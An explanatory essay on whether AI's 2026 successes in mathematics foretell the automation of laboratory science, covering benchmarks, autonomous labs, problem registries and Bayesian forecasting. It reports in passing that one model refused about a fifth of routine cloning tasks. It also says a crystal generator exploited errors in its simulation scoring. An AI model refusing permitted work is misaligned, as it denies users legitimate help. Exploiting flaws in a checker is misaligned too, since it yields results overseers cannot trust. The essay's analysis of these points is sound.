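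Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* reports that Co-Scientist, the company's AI agent for scientific research, proposed a correct hypothesis about antibiotic resistance. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team in London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance. In 2024, before they had published the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five possible explanations. The one it ranked first matched the team's answer, that the superbugs acquire viral tails that let them jump between host species.

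Co-Scientist correctly forecast an unpublished result, but this is a single case that the developer chose to publicise. Penadés's description of the problem may also have ruled out many alternatives before Co-Scientist started. Google DeepMind writes that the insight would have saved the team years. It would have saved them the search for an explanation, but not the experiments that showed it was right.

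### Predicting which designs will work

Protein design allows a larger test of prediction, because each design is in effect a forecast that a particular molecule will work. In one Anthropic project, Claude designed binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that two Claude models designed binders for 15 targets, and that over 20% of each model's designs worked. People chose the targets and wrote the initial prompt, but had little involvement in the design work after that. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside laboratories tested the designs and that Claude succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets.

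A 20% hit rate is very useful in a laboratory, though it would be terrible for a theorem prover without a proof checker. If each design has an independent 20% chance of working, a biologist who tests 14 of them has about a 96% chance of finding at least one working design. A high hit rate also means that a design that passes a noisy test is more likely to work, as in the earlier assay example.

Claude's hit rate varied widely around this average, from 0% on some targets to as high as 90% on others. If the true rate for a new target were 2%, testing 14 designs would give only a 25% chance of finding at least one hit. Most of the targets are also common benchmarks that researchers have studied extensively, so Claude may do worse on proteins with less published research.

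### Planning an experiment

Molecular cloning is one of the most routine jobs in biology. A scientist cuts pieces out of existing DNA, joins them into a ring called a plasmid and puts the plasmid into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia et al., 2026) tested whether AI systems can plan this work. Most of the researchers work at Benchling, which provides electronic laboratory notebooks. Of the 65 tasks, 50 come from real notebooks.

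In these 50 tasks, a scientist asks for a particular plasmid and supplies up to eight others as starting materials. One request is to replace a green fluorescent protein with a red one and make a small change to the protein attached to it. The AI system writes a protocol listing the exact laboratory steps, and a simulator carries them out. The protocol passes if it ends with a single isolated product that has exactly the right DNA sequence, whatever route it takes.

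GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 27.0% of its attempts at these tasks. It scored 30.6% across all 65 tasks, including 15 in which it had to decide what to build. Each system had ten attempts at every protocol task, and GPT-6 Astra solved 72% of the tasks at least once.

If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a system with success rate *p* would solve a task at least once in ten attempts with probability

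1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

The table compares this figure with what happened.

| System | One attempt | Ten attempts, if tasks were equally hard | Ten attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.0% | 96% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19.0% | 88% | 58% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16.4% | 83% | 66% |

The measured figures are lower because some tasks are much harder than others. GPT-6 Astra's 135 successful attempts all came from 36 tasks, on which it succeeded in nearly four out of ten attempts. It failed all ten attempts at each of the other 14 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than GPT-6.1 Sol on single attempts but worse over ten attempts, because its successes were concentrated on fewer tasks.

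Ten attempts help only if there is a way to identify the right one. A biologist who chose one of GPT-6 Astra's ten protocols at random would have only a 27% chance of getting a good one. The benchmark's simulator could identify a good protocol, as Lean identifies a correct proof, if it modelled everything that can go wrong. However, Sivakumar and colleagues warn that it doesn't capture all the variation in materials, handling and growth. Testing the protocols in the lab would be more reliable but far slower, since cloning errors often become apparent only after days or weeks.

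The systems rarely got the requested sequence wrong. Of GPT-6 Astra's 365 failures, the simulator attributed only five to a wrong final sequence and 246 to primers, the short pieces of DNA that mark where copying starts. Often each primer was suitable alone but the two would not work together, for instance because they would stick to each other. The simulator stops at the first serious error, so some of these protocols may have had other faults.

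Other failures showed a weaker grasp of the experiment's purpose. One task involved the signals in a gene that stop the cell's protein-making machinery. Sometimes the machinery continues past a stop signal, and sometimes it stops and then restarts further along. Both can produce the same glow in a test using a light-emitting protein, so the experiment needs a control to distinguish them. The eight AI systems submitted 39 sets of DNA designs for this task. All four basic designs were correct in 38 of the sets, but none of the 39 included the control, even though several systems wrote that the machinery might restart.

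Without the control, the experiment would run perfectly but its result would fit two explanations, which is Duhem's problem on a small scale. A simulator that checks only whether the DNA is correct would not detect the missing control. In the benchmark, experts had to decide in advance which designs the experiment needed.

Sivakumar and colleagues note that a failed plan usually reads as complete and well reasoned, so only someone who knows the subject will see the mistake. Beginners would benefit most from an AI system's advice but are also the most likely to waste a week following a bad plan. The scores may understate what some models can do. For example, Gemini 4 Argon refused in 104 of its 500 attempts at the protocol tasks, and each refusal lowered its score.

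### Running the instruments

AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, can carry out plans like these. Users describe what they want in ordinary language, and AI agents plan and run the experiment. *Nature* published the results on 4 November 2026, and an earlier version of the paper, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, explains how the system works:

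1. A planning agent drafts a procedure. Another agent searches the literature for it, and a third checks which chemicals are in stock.
2. A programming agent converts the procedure into code for the robot arms, pipettes and other instruments.
3. An execution agent schedules the code, runs it and returns the measurements.
4. If the result isn't good enough, a further agent suggests a reason, and the planning agent revises the procedure.

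The language models need a description of what each machine can do, so AutoDNA breaks the machines down into simple functions, such as "set temperature" and "start" for a machine that heats and cools samples. When programming a test for particular DNA sequences, the programming agent produced working code with these descriptions but only vague pseudocode without them. It also added an unrequested step to close the tubes before heating them, which stops the liquid from evaporating. When it reviewed its code, it found that it had left out the transfer of a chemical, and the machines would have heated and measured empty wells.

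Wu and colleagues also asked AutoDNA to improve a method that uses enzymes to build DNA one letter at a time. The agents tried a different washing liquid, added a detergent-like chemical and raised the concentrations of several ingredients. Within five rounds, the yield per step rose from 93% to about 98%. The agents then tried to shorten the reaction, but stopped when the yield fell. A separate measurement of the final method gave an average yield of 97.7%, comparable to the best results from human scientists.

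A few percentage points of yield per step make a large difference because the losses accumulate. If each step succeeds with probability *y*, the share of strands complete after *n* steps is *y*ⁿ. For the eight-letter strand that AutoDNA made, the share is 56% at a yield of 93% and 83% at 97.7%. For a 100-letter strand, the same improvement in yield raises the share from less than 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10.

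The conditions favoured AI because the agents had a single number to improve and could measure it within hours, and the differences between rounds were large enough to see. AutoDNA could also run several procedures together. EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026) reports that this made the work 3.2 times faster in the published version.

In the longest demonstration, AutoDNA encoded a message as DNA, made and stored the DNA, then sequenced it and recovered the text exactly. The message was "Intelligence is the ability to adapt to change", according to InternetUA's *У Китаї створили лабораторію, якою керує штучний інтелект* (2026). 江 (2026) reports in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* that the demonstration took 11,382 hardware operations.

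Few laboratories could run so many operations without a fault. If each operation had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and any failure ruined the experiment, about 32% of such runs would succeed. AutoDNA monitors its instruments and can switch to a spare one, but people still had to build and configure the laboratory, prepare and replenish the chemicals, deal with a few equipment failures and interpret some of the results (Turner 2026, *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*).

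In these demonstrations, people already knew what a good result would look like. The stored message was known in advance, and human scientists had already reached similar yields. In another test, AutoDNA found a cancer-related mutation in a DNA sample that a clinical test had already found. Using known answers is the right way to test whether a new laboratory works. However, these results show only that AutoDNA can carry out and improve techniques, not that it can discover something and recognise that the discovery is real.

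In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic materials, reported that it had autonomously produced dozens of new ones within days. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the paper was later corrected. The robots had done the physical work quickly, but the conclusions were less reliable.

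Living material brings further problems. *Nature*'s AutoDNA paper covers only DNA and RNA, not cells or animals. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists common faults in biological experiments, including contamination, mixed-up samples, drifting conditions and failures that produce no error message. An experienced technician might notice that a culture looks cloudy, but a robot can detect this only if it has a sensor for cloudiness and an agent can interpret the reading.

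Other groups are connecting language models to laboratories. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a project in which an OpenAI model designed experiments for a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and used the results to design the next ones. Jiang (2026) presents ProtoPilot, a system of agents that turns a biologist's intention into a protocol and then into code for the machines. Its tests include real experiments as well as 294 tasks based on expert protocols, because a protocol can read well and still include steps that a machine can't perform.

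### Analysing the data

Many experiments produce data that need days of work on a computer. In RNA sequencing, for example, biologists read millions of short pieces of RNA to learn which genes are active in a sample. They discard poor readings, match the rest to genes, count the matches for each gene, and use statistics to find genes whose activity has changed. Each step involves choices that experts make differently. Three reasonable options at each of these four steps would give 81 ways to analyse the same data, and they would not all produce the same list of genes.

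Galaxy Project's *Eight LLMs, one RNA-seq dataset* (2026) tested whether AI agents reach the right conclusion when asked to repeat a published analysis. The project, which runs a public platform for analysing biological data, gave eight leading language models the data from a 2023 study of *Candida auris*, a fungus that infects people. The original study had identified a protein that helps the fungus stick to surfaces. Six of the eight models reproduced the main result.

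Eight attempts at one study are too few to estimate a general success rate. If each model had the same chance of success, six successes in eight attempts would be compatible with a chance anywhere from about 35% to 97%. The models' training data may also have included a description of the published result, which would have made the result easier to find. People had already chosen the question, designed the experiment and collected clean data.

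*BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a wider range of analyses, with instructions that specified exactly which files to produce. The best agents could often complete multi-step analyses, but they were less reliable when the researchers deliberately altered the inputs. This is a serious weakness in practice because laboratory data may include a mislabelled sample or a damaged file, and an agent that doesn't notice can produce a tidy but completely wrong result.

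Data analysis is probably the stage of laboratory science where AI can take over most of the work soonest. It needs no robots, and an agent can rerun an analysis in many ways to see whether the conclusion holds. Automating it could also save experts a lot of time. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that some parts of the software for such work take experts days to months to build.

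### More ideas than anyone can test

If AI speeds up hypotheses, planning and analysis more than it speeds up experiments, untested ideas should accumulate. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, found signs of this. The researchers analysed about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, catalogued more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain.

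The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they spent on more research. In the same survey, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the previous two years, such as physical experiments or data collection, and 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

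Suppose a laboratory has eight ideas worth testing each month and can test ten. If AI raises the number of ideas to 14, the laboratory can test only two more than before, and its backlog grows by four a month. A 75% increase in ideas has produced a 25% increase in experiments, and more ideas would not raise the number of experiments any further.

A backlog at least lets scientists choose which ideas to test. If the laboratory can tell which ten of the 14 ideas are most promising, its experiments will succeed more often, even though it runs no more of them. The value of extra ideas depends on how well someone can rank them. Co-Scientist's ranking of Penadés's hypothesis is encouraging, but one correct ranking is little evidence that the system would usually put the right idea first.

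Checking AI's work takes up some of the time it saves. Codreanu told Hall that, among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output and 46% spend more than a quarter. A quarter of seven hours saved would be an hour and three quarters. These figures and the seven hours are based on the scientists' own estimates. The survey recruited people through online panels, so it may have included too many enthusiastic users of AI.

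Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. When scientists were exploring possible directions, they often asked ChatGPT what to investigate, but when working out a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. The scientists followed up on about a third of its answers to clarify, check or revise them, and did so more often when the work needed more expertise.

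Most of these scientists were therefore still using AI as an assistant on separate tasks, which falls short of automating their fields. However, the messages show how people choose to use AI, not the most it could do.

### Poor feedback, or too few robots and training tasks?

AI may be less capable in laboratory science than in mathematics because experiments give poorer feedback than a proof checker does. Codreanu told Hall that how long it takes to check AI's output affects which types of work it can do. If feedback is the main obstacle, building more laboratories will help only gradually, since many results will still be slow and noisy.

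AI's lag in laboratory science may be temporary, because companies are only now building the robots and the training tasks. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that existing systems can automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Anthropic formed its biology team, which runs experiments and trains Claude in biology, only in spring 2026. In November a subsidiary of the Chinese sequencing company MGI Tech opened a laboratory where AI agents can order experiments over the internet and use the results for reinforcement learning. The announcement, in DoNews' *华大智造发布AI驱动云端自主实验室SE-Fab-SynBio*, mentions only one completed test of the whole process, so it is better evidence of investment than of results.

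BenchBench-Cloning helps to separate these explanations because it involves neither noisy experiments nor robots. Its simulator gives a definite result for every protocol, and GPT-6 Astra still failed 73% of the time, so poor feedback during the test can't be the reason. The reason could be a lack of suitable training tasks, in which case scores should rise quickly once developers train models with simulators of this kind. Quick improvement seems likely for mistakes such as incompatible primers, because primer compatibility follows known rules. It is less likely for the missing control, because an automatic checker can reward a good control only if someone has already worked out which alternative explanations the experiment must exclude.

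AutoDNA's improved yields also favour the view that robots and tasks have been the main obstacle, at least for short experiments with a clear measurement. General language models did well in these experiments once they had instruments they could operate. The A-Lab's correction fits the feedback explanation better, since its robots worked and the difficulty was in deciding what they had made. Experiments on animals also fit that explanation better, because a robot can feed and weigh mice but can't speed up the growth of a tumour.

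More laboratory robots will make it easier to tell whether the main obstacle for AI systems is noisy feedback or a shortage of equipment and training tasks. Some experiments are equally easy to automate but differ greatly in how noisy their results are. If AI systems improve at about the same rate on both kinds, the shortage was the main obstacle. If they improve only where the results are clear, the main obstacle was noisy feedback.

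## Which scientific problems resemble mathematical ones?

A single project can include some tasks that resemble mathematics and others that don't. Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system by searching a database, which is similar to using a computer to look for a counterexample. But biologists have to run experiments to find out what the system does. AI's success in mathematics is weaker evidence that AI will soon replace the experiments than that it will soon do more of the searching.

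A forecaster would therefore like to know which open problems need new experiments. The Michigan Institute for Computational Discovery and Engineering (MICDE), at the University of Michigan, has started a public list of important problems that don't need them, in collaboration with OpenAI and two US national laboratories, Los Alamos and Argonne.

### The Scientific Challenge Atlas

MICDE's *The Scientific Challenge Atlas* divides scientific problems into three classes and accepts only A and B.

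| Class | What is missing |
|---|---|
| A: pure reasoning | Someone to work out an answer that existing data and theory already contain |
| B: search over a trusted model | Computing power, and good judgement about what to compute |
| C: measurement | New facts about the world |

In an earlier description of the project, MICDE called problems that need new facts "waiting on the world" and problems that don't "waiting on the decision". With a strong enough AI, someone would only have to decide to work on the second kind and pay for the computing.

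In August 2026 the Atlas had four entries, all in theoretical physics, according to MICDE's *A public registry of machine-reachable scientific problems*. The list doesn't label them by class, but two of them illustrate classes A and B fairly well.

One entry concerns vertex operator algebras, mathematical structures that describe certain two-dimensional quantum theories. The University of Hamburg's *Classifying conformal field theories by means of the Leech lattice* compares classifying them to sorting butterflies into species. Each has a number called its central charge, which roughly measures how much the theory contains. In 1993 the physicist Bert Schellekens conjectured that there are exactly 71 of a certain type with central charge 24. The Atlas entry is about a hypothetical one with central charge 48 and as few low-energy states as the rules allow. Mathematicians already know how many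 states it would need at each energy level, because the numbers are the coefficients in

*J*(*q*)² − 393,767 = *q*⁻² + 1 + 42,987,520*q* + 40,491,909,396*q*² + …

where *J*(*q*) = *q*⁻¹ + 196,884*q* + 21,493,760*q*² + … is a well-known function. The open question is whether any such structure exists. Someone could answer it by constructing one or by proving that it's impossible, and Lean could in principle check either answer. This is a class A problem and is really just mathematics, so AI's success with other conjectures is direct evidence that it could solve this one.

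Another entry is the question of how a theory of gravity called *N* = 8 supergravity behaves at seven loops. Physicists calculate the outcome of a particle collision as a series of corrections, and each additional loop makes the result more precise but takes much more work to calculate. If a correction is infinite, the theory is probably incomplete. 4gravitons' *The Road to Seven-Loop Supergravity* (2017) explains that in four dimensions (three of space and one of time) this theory could not produce an infinite correction before seven loops. For comparison, the most precise predictions that experiments had tested, in other theories, went to four loops.

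The number seven comes from counting powers of momentum. A correction with *L* loops in *D* dimensions has *L*(*D* − 2) + 2 of them, and the theory's symmetries appear to rule out infinities in four dimensions with fewer than 16 powers. Setting *L*(*D* − 2) + 2 = 16 with *D* = 4 gives *L* = 7. With five loops, the same equation gives *D* = 4.8. The formulas still work when *D* is not a whole number, and in 2018 physicists found an infinity at five loops in 4.8 dimensions. That makes an infinity at seven loops in four dimensions more likely, but only the seven-loop calculation can settle whether there is one.

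This entry is closest to class B because the rules of the calculation are known exactly and the difficulty is in carrying it out. The fit is imperfect because MICDE describes class B as a search through many combinations using a validated model, and no experiment has confirmed that supergravity describes nature. That doesn't matter here, since the question is about the theory itself. A more typical class B problem would be to simulate many candidate materials to find one with a useful property. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes AI agents that run complex materials simulations from start to finish, but the Atlas had no materials problems yet.

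Class C problems are outside the Atlas. Plesa (2026), in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data*, gives the example of a white blood cell chasing bacteria. To predict what the cell will do next, a biologist would need to know which genes are active, which proteins are present and where. The best method measures about 20,000 variables but kills the cell, so it provides only one snapshot. According to Plesa, biologists can get any two of speed, breadth and a living cell from an instrument, but not all three.

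More snapshots might not help. Suppose that half the cells in every sample have a certain gene switched on. Those cells might keep it on permanently while the others never use it, or every cell might keep switching it on and off. Both explanations predict the same snapshots, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 however many cells the biologist measures. Watching a few living cells for long enough would show which explanation is right, and biologists can often do that for a single gene. To do it for thousands of genes at once, they would need a new instrument, however good the AI that analyses the data.

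### Who sorts the problems, and how they can get it wrong

Submitters make the first judgement about whether a problem belongs in the Atlas, and editors then assess the submission. MICDE's *Problem Submission Template* (2026) requires submitters to explain why no new experiment is necessary, which existing information a solver would use and what the main obstacle is. They must also estimate the computing required and describe how an independent group could check an answer.

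Neither the submitter nor the editors can always know whether the existing data are enough. An AI system might spend months on a supposed class A problem and find five theories that all fit the data. Those months of work would have been needed to discover that the problem belongs in class C.

People can also wrongly place a problem in class B because they trust a model too much. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that funds research, lists cases where conventional models of materials and molecules fail, including realistic surfaces, disordered systems and molecules that keep changing shape. It wants AI methods that experimenters could trust when choosing what to make or measure, which implies that current models often aren't reliable enough to guide those choices.

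Searching makes a model's errors more harmful. Suppose the true quality of candidate materials follows a bell curve, and the simulation's errors follow another of the same width. If an AI system simulates 10,000 candidates and picks the one that looks best, on average half of that candidate's apparent advantage over a typical one will be error. The crystal generator had a worse version of this problem because it learned where the simulation was wrong.

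Even purely mathematical searches can go wrong in this way. Karthik Duraisamy of MICDE notes in *Math breakthroughs, AI systems & the value of feedback* that checking AlphaEvolve's results became fragile when the scoring allowed small numerical errors. For instance, if a circle-packing program ignores overlaps smaller than a millionth of a unit, a search may return a "record" that depends on those overlaps.

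People can also make the opposite mistake and look for new data when they need a new idea. Astronomers searched for an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but the measurements they already had were enough to point to a better theory of gravity. Explaining the orbit was a class A problem in hindsight, but it looked like class C in 1860, when the same approach had recently worked for Neptune.

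MICDE hypothesizes that a "meaningful fraction" of important unsolved problems are limited only by our ability to reason and compute. The four entries can't show whether this is true, because they come from one of the most mathematical parts of science. The biology and computational science lists were empty in August, though this may only mean that nobody had added problems yet. MICDE plans to list thousands of problems eventually.

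Even a long list would show only which problems AI could solve without new data, not whether it is good enough to solve them. The follow-up papers that Welleck asked AI agents to write were in subjects well suited to computers, such as computational chemistry and scientific machine learning, but none met all the scientists' conditions.

### The Millennium Problems for Biology

In September 2026, FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI systems for biology, and its spin-off company Edison Scientific responded to the mathematical results by publishing twelve biology challenges named after the Millennium Prize Problems. Samuel Rodriques, who leads both organisations, called the list "the last reasonable eval [test] for AI in biology". Torres (2026) reports in *No. 027*, a newsletter about AI and science, that Rodriques chose only problems whose answers a standard wet lab could check within days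 to weeks.

Edison Scientific and FutureHouse's *The Millennium Problems for Biology* gives a precise test for each challenge. The second challenge is to freeze live adult mice and revive them. The mice cannot be specially bred, must stay frozen (or in a glass-like solid state without ice crystals) for at least 24 hours, and must suffer no permanent harm. More than 99% must survive.

The survival requirement makes the test large. To be 95% confident that the survival rate is above 99%, a laboratory would have to revive 299 mice without a single death. If the true rate were exactly 99%, *n* mice would all survive with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 299. A large laboratory could run the test in weeks, and few people would dispute the result.

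The third challenge is to make a "reverse translatase", an enzyme that would read a protein and write its sequence as RNA or DNA. No known enzyme does this. Cells work in the other direction, making proteins by reading RNA three letters at a time and adding the matching amino acid, one of the 20 building blocks of proteins. A reverse translatase would let biologists read proteins with the fast, cheap machines that already read DNA.

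To test a candidate enzyme, a laboratory makes at least 100 random protein chains, each at least 50 amino acids long, and mixes them together. The enzyme must convert them into RNA, DNA or something similar that ordinary laboratory methods can read. From the result, the researchers must recover the original sequences with at least 90% accuracy, without looking up possible answers in a list. On average, each reading must cover at least 25 amino acids and have a quality score *Q* of at least 10, where

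*Q* = −10 × log₁₀(*p*)

and *p* is the estimated chance of an error, so a score of 10 means one error in ten.

A useless enzyme would almost never pass the test by luck. Random guessing would have less than a 1 in 10⁵² chance of getting 45 out of 50 amino acids right for even one chain. Contaminated samples or cheating could still make the result wrong, but the test is nearly as reliable as Lean.

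### A clear final test doesn't make the search cheap

In mathematics, Lean checks the finished proof and also the thousands of failed attempts that come before it, at almost no cost. The biology challenges have clear final tests, but these don't help much with the failed attempts. The difference is easier to see if we write the total cost of a discovery as

*N* × *c* + *F*

where *N* is the number of attempts, *c* is the cost of finding out how good each one is, and *F* is the cost of the final test. Rodriques's selection rule keeps *F* fairly low but puts no limit on *N* or *c*.

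Suppose a laboratory can freeze 100 mice at a time and watches them for two weeks after reviving them, so each batch takes 15 days. The final test needs three batches, or about six weeks. If the laboratory first has to try 10,000 procedures on one mouse each, the search will take 100 batches, or just over four years. Lean could check 10,000 short proofs in under three hours at one per second. One mouse per procedure is optimistic, because a mouse could die for reasons unrelated to the freezing.

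Researchers trying to freeze and revive a mouse would sensibly start with something smaller, such as a kidney. Splitting up the problem this way resembles proving lemmas separately, which makes a difficult proof much easier to find. But each test on a kidney is still an experiment, and success with every organ separately would not guarantee success with the whole mouse. For example, the heart might need faster cooling than the brain can tolerate. Lean can confirm that a set of lemmas implies a theorem, but researchers could confirm that the methods for each organ work together only by testing them on a whole mouse.

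The reverse translatase poses a different difficulty because its final test barely distinguishes bad attempts from promising ones. The enzyme has to recognise each amino acid, attach the right letters and move along to the next. A design that did only two of these things would probably produce nothing readable, just like a random protein. Researchers also cannot test every possibility, since there are about 10³⁹⁰ possible proteins with 300 amino acids. They would have to devise separate experiments to measure partial progress.

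Attempts in biology aren't always expensive. Biologists can test millions of variants of an enzyme in one experiment by arranging for only the cells with a working variant to grow. This is more promising for the fourth challenge, improving Rubisco, the enzyme that plants use to capture carbon dioxide, than for making a reverse translatase. Researchers can start from a natural Rubisco that already works and look for small improvements, but for a reverse translatase they would first need a variant with some faint activity. The new Rubisco must be at least as selective for carbon dioxide over oxygen as one from a red alga, and at least as fast as the one in maize.

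AI can reduce the number of attempts needed (*N*) by proposing better candidates, and robots can reduce the time and materials each attempt takes (*c*). But Zitnik notes that tests in biomedicine are often only partly informative, which raises *N* because researchers learn less from each failure. The mathematical results of 2026 came from systems that could make an enormous number of attempts when *c* was tiny. They are little guide to how many attempts the same systems would need if each one used a mouse and took two weeks.

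Two of the challenges forbid experiments during the search. In the eighth, a team must design enzymes that cut proteins at chosen places in living cells. After the team learns its 20 targets, it has 24 hours to produce the designs and may do no laboratory work until the final test. More than 80% must succeed, or at least 17 of the 20. If the targets are independent, a system with a true success rate of 70% would pass about 11% of the time, and one with a rate of 90% would pass about 87% of the time. The ninth challenge sets similar rules for designing proteins that must enter living cells and attach to a target there.

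A team could pass only if it already had a model good enough to replace those experiments. It could spend years collecting laboratory data to build one, since the rules restrict only what happens after the targets arrive. With the model, designing each new enzyme would be a class B problem. Much of the progress in such a field might therefore come from experiments that make later ones unnecessary, and AI has already benefited from such experiments in protein science.

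### Learning from records instead of proofs

AlphaFold is the best-known example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and measuring that shape can take a laboratory months or years. By 2020 the Protein Data Bank, the public collection that AlphaFold learned from, held about 170,000 measured shapes. Earlier scientists had therefore already done most of the work represented by *c* in the formula above.

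The final test was also clear. In a contest held every two years, organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, and teams try to predict them. The main score is

(*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

where *P*₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the measured position, *P*₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. If the percentages are 80, 90, 98 and 100, the score is 92. In 2020 the second version of AlphaFold had a median score of 92.4, close to the accuracy of many experiments.

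Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024) called AlphaFold the biggest AI breakthrough in science up to that time. Biologists now routinely look up its predictions in a free database of more than 200 million proteins and use them to plan experiments and interpret unclear measurements. They still need experiments to learn how a protein moves, what it does in a cell and whether a drug that attaches to it will help a patient. AlphaFold automated much of one step that used to delay many others. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026) describes Google DeepMind's strategy as looking for such "root node" bottlenecks.

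Weather forecasting has similar advantages. Meteorologists have decades of records to train a model on, and they can score a storm forecast by the distance between the storm's predicted and actual positions. They don't need to run an experiment, because they can observe the outcome within days. Google DeepMind released an AI model for hurricanes in June 2025, and during that year's Atlantic season it predicted storms' paths better than the leading conventional models, which calculate the weather from the laws of physics. People still maintain the satellites and aircraft that supply the model's data, and they decide when to issue warnings.

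Neither AlphaFold nor the hurricane model needed a proof checker, and AI's progress in mathematics would have been a poor guide to when they would arrive. AlphaFold succeeded in 2020, four years before AI reached a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The hurricane model had its successful season in 2025, before AI began to solve the hardest open problems in mathematics.

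This route works best where people have recorded many examples, can score predictions automatically and expect new cases to resemble old ones. Protein shapes and storm tracks meet all three conditions. The white blood cell does not meet the first, because nobody has recorded thousands of variables in the same living cell from one moment to the next. AI systems that write good code could help researchers build systems like AlphaFold sooner in fields that already have such records, but in other fields someone would have to make the measurements first.

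## How far should the results move a forecast?

To update on the mathematical results, a forecaster multiplies the prior odds that AI is about to automate empirical science by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results if it is, divided by their probability if it is not. If the two probabilities are almost equal, the results should hardly change the forecast, however impressive they are.

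### An example with invented numbers

The hypothesis in this example is that empirical science will follow mathematics, with AI automating it by the end of 2036. The forecaster starts by giving this a 40% probability, or odds of 2 to 3. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Evidence | Probability if science follows | Probability if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
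| Proofs of famous conjectures | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 47% |
| Strong results on physics calculations | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 64% |
| Weak results in laboratories | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 50% |

The proofs change the forecast least because Lean's automatic proof checking could have made AI good at mathematics whether or not AI was going to automate empirical science. Physics calculations have no equivalent checker, so success there would be more surprising if AI's abilities were confined to mathematics. Weak laboratory results are more likely if AI isn't going to automate empirical science soon, so they lower the forecast.

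Most disagreements about the mathematical results are about the 0.6 in the first row. Someone who thinks no system could prove the Riemann hypothesis without a very general ability to reason might put 0.2 there instead. The likelihood ratio would then be 4, and the final forecast would be 75%.

The calculation multiplies the three ratios, which is correct only if the results are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. But mathematics and physics may have improved for the same reason, such as better pretraining. In the extreme case, AI does well at physics calculations only if it also does well at mathematics. The probability of both successes is then the probability of success in physics, which is 0.6 under the hypothesis and 0.3 otherwise, so their combined ratio is 2, not 1.33 × 2 = 2.67. The forecast rises to 57% instead of 64%, and the laboratory results bring it down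 to 43% instead of 50%, so in that case most of the original rise from 40% to 50% came from counting the shared cause twice.

The same mistake is easier to make within mathematics. The theorems from 2026 came from a few similar models within a few months, so after the first two or three, each new one adds very little evidence. A forecaster who treated ten of them as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.33, would go from 40% to 92%.

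### The olympiad bet

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote down in advance how much a mathematical result would change his views. In November 2021, while arguing with Eliezer Yudkowsky about how AI would develop, he found that they disagreed about how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the probability at 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. Christiano gave a 4% probability to an AI solving a contest's hardest problem.

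Christiano wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world roughly as much as the industrial revolution did, from 25% to 40%. That doubles the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, a likelihood ratio of 2. He would also raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. A silver medal would change neither figure.

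Christiano also offered Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit" for a win, meaning that people would double the weight they gave Yudkowsky's views relative to Christiano's, because Yudkowsky had given the medal twice the probability that Christiano had. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Commenters thought that doubling anyone's weight was too much for a question that neither man had studied closely, and Christiano largely agreed.

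Christiano thought the bet would reveal little about deeper questions, such as how intelligence works or whether progress is smooth in fields where many people compete. He had never worked on theorem proving, and investment in it had been low, so a surprise there might only mean that his intuition about the field was poor. One commenter believed that most deep learning researchers would have given a probability above 16%. Yudkowsky said less about what a win would show. He stressed that they had reached this question only after he had named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years.

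Two AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed the result when a prediction market on the question paid out. Neither system solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest by his definition. He had said that a gold medal without the hardest problems would change his views somewhat less.

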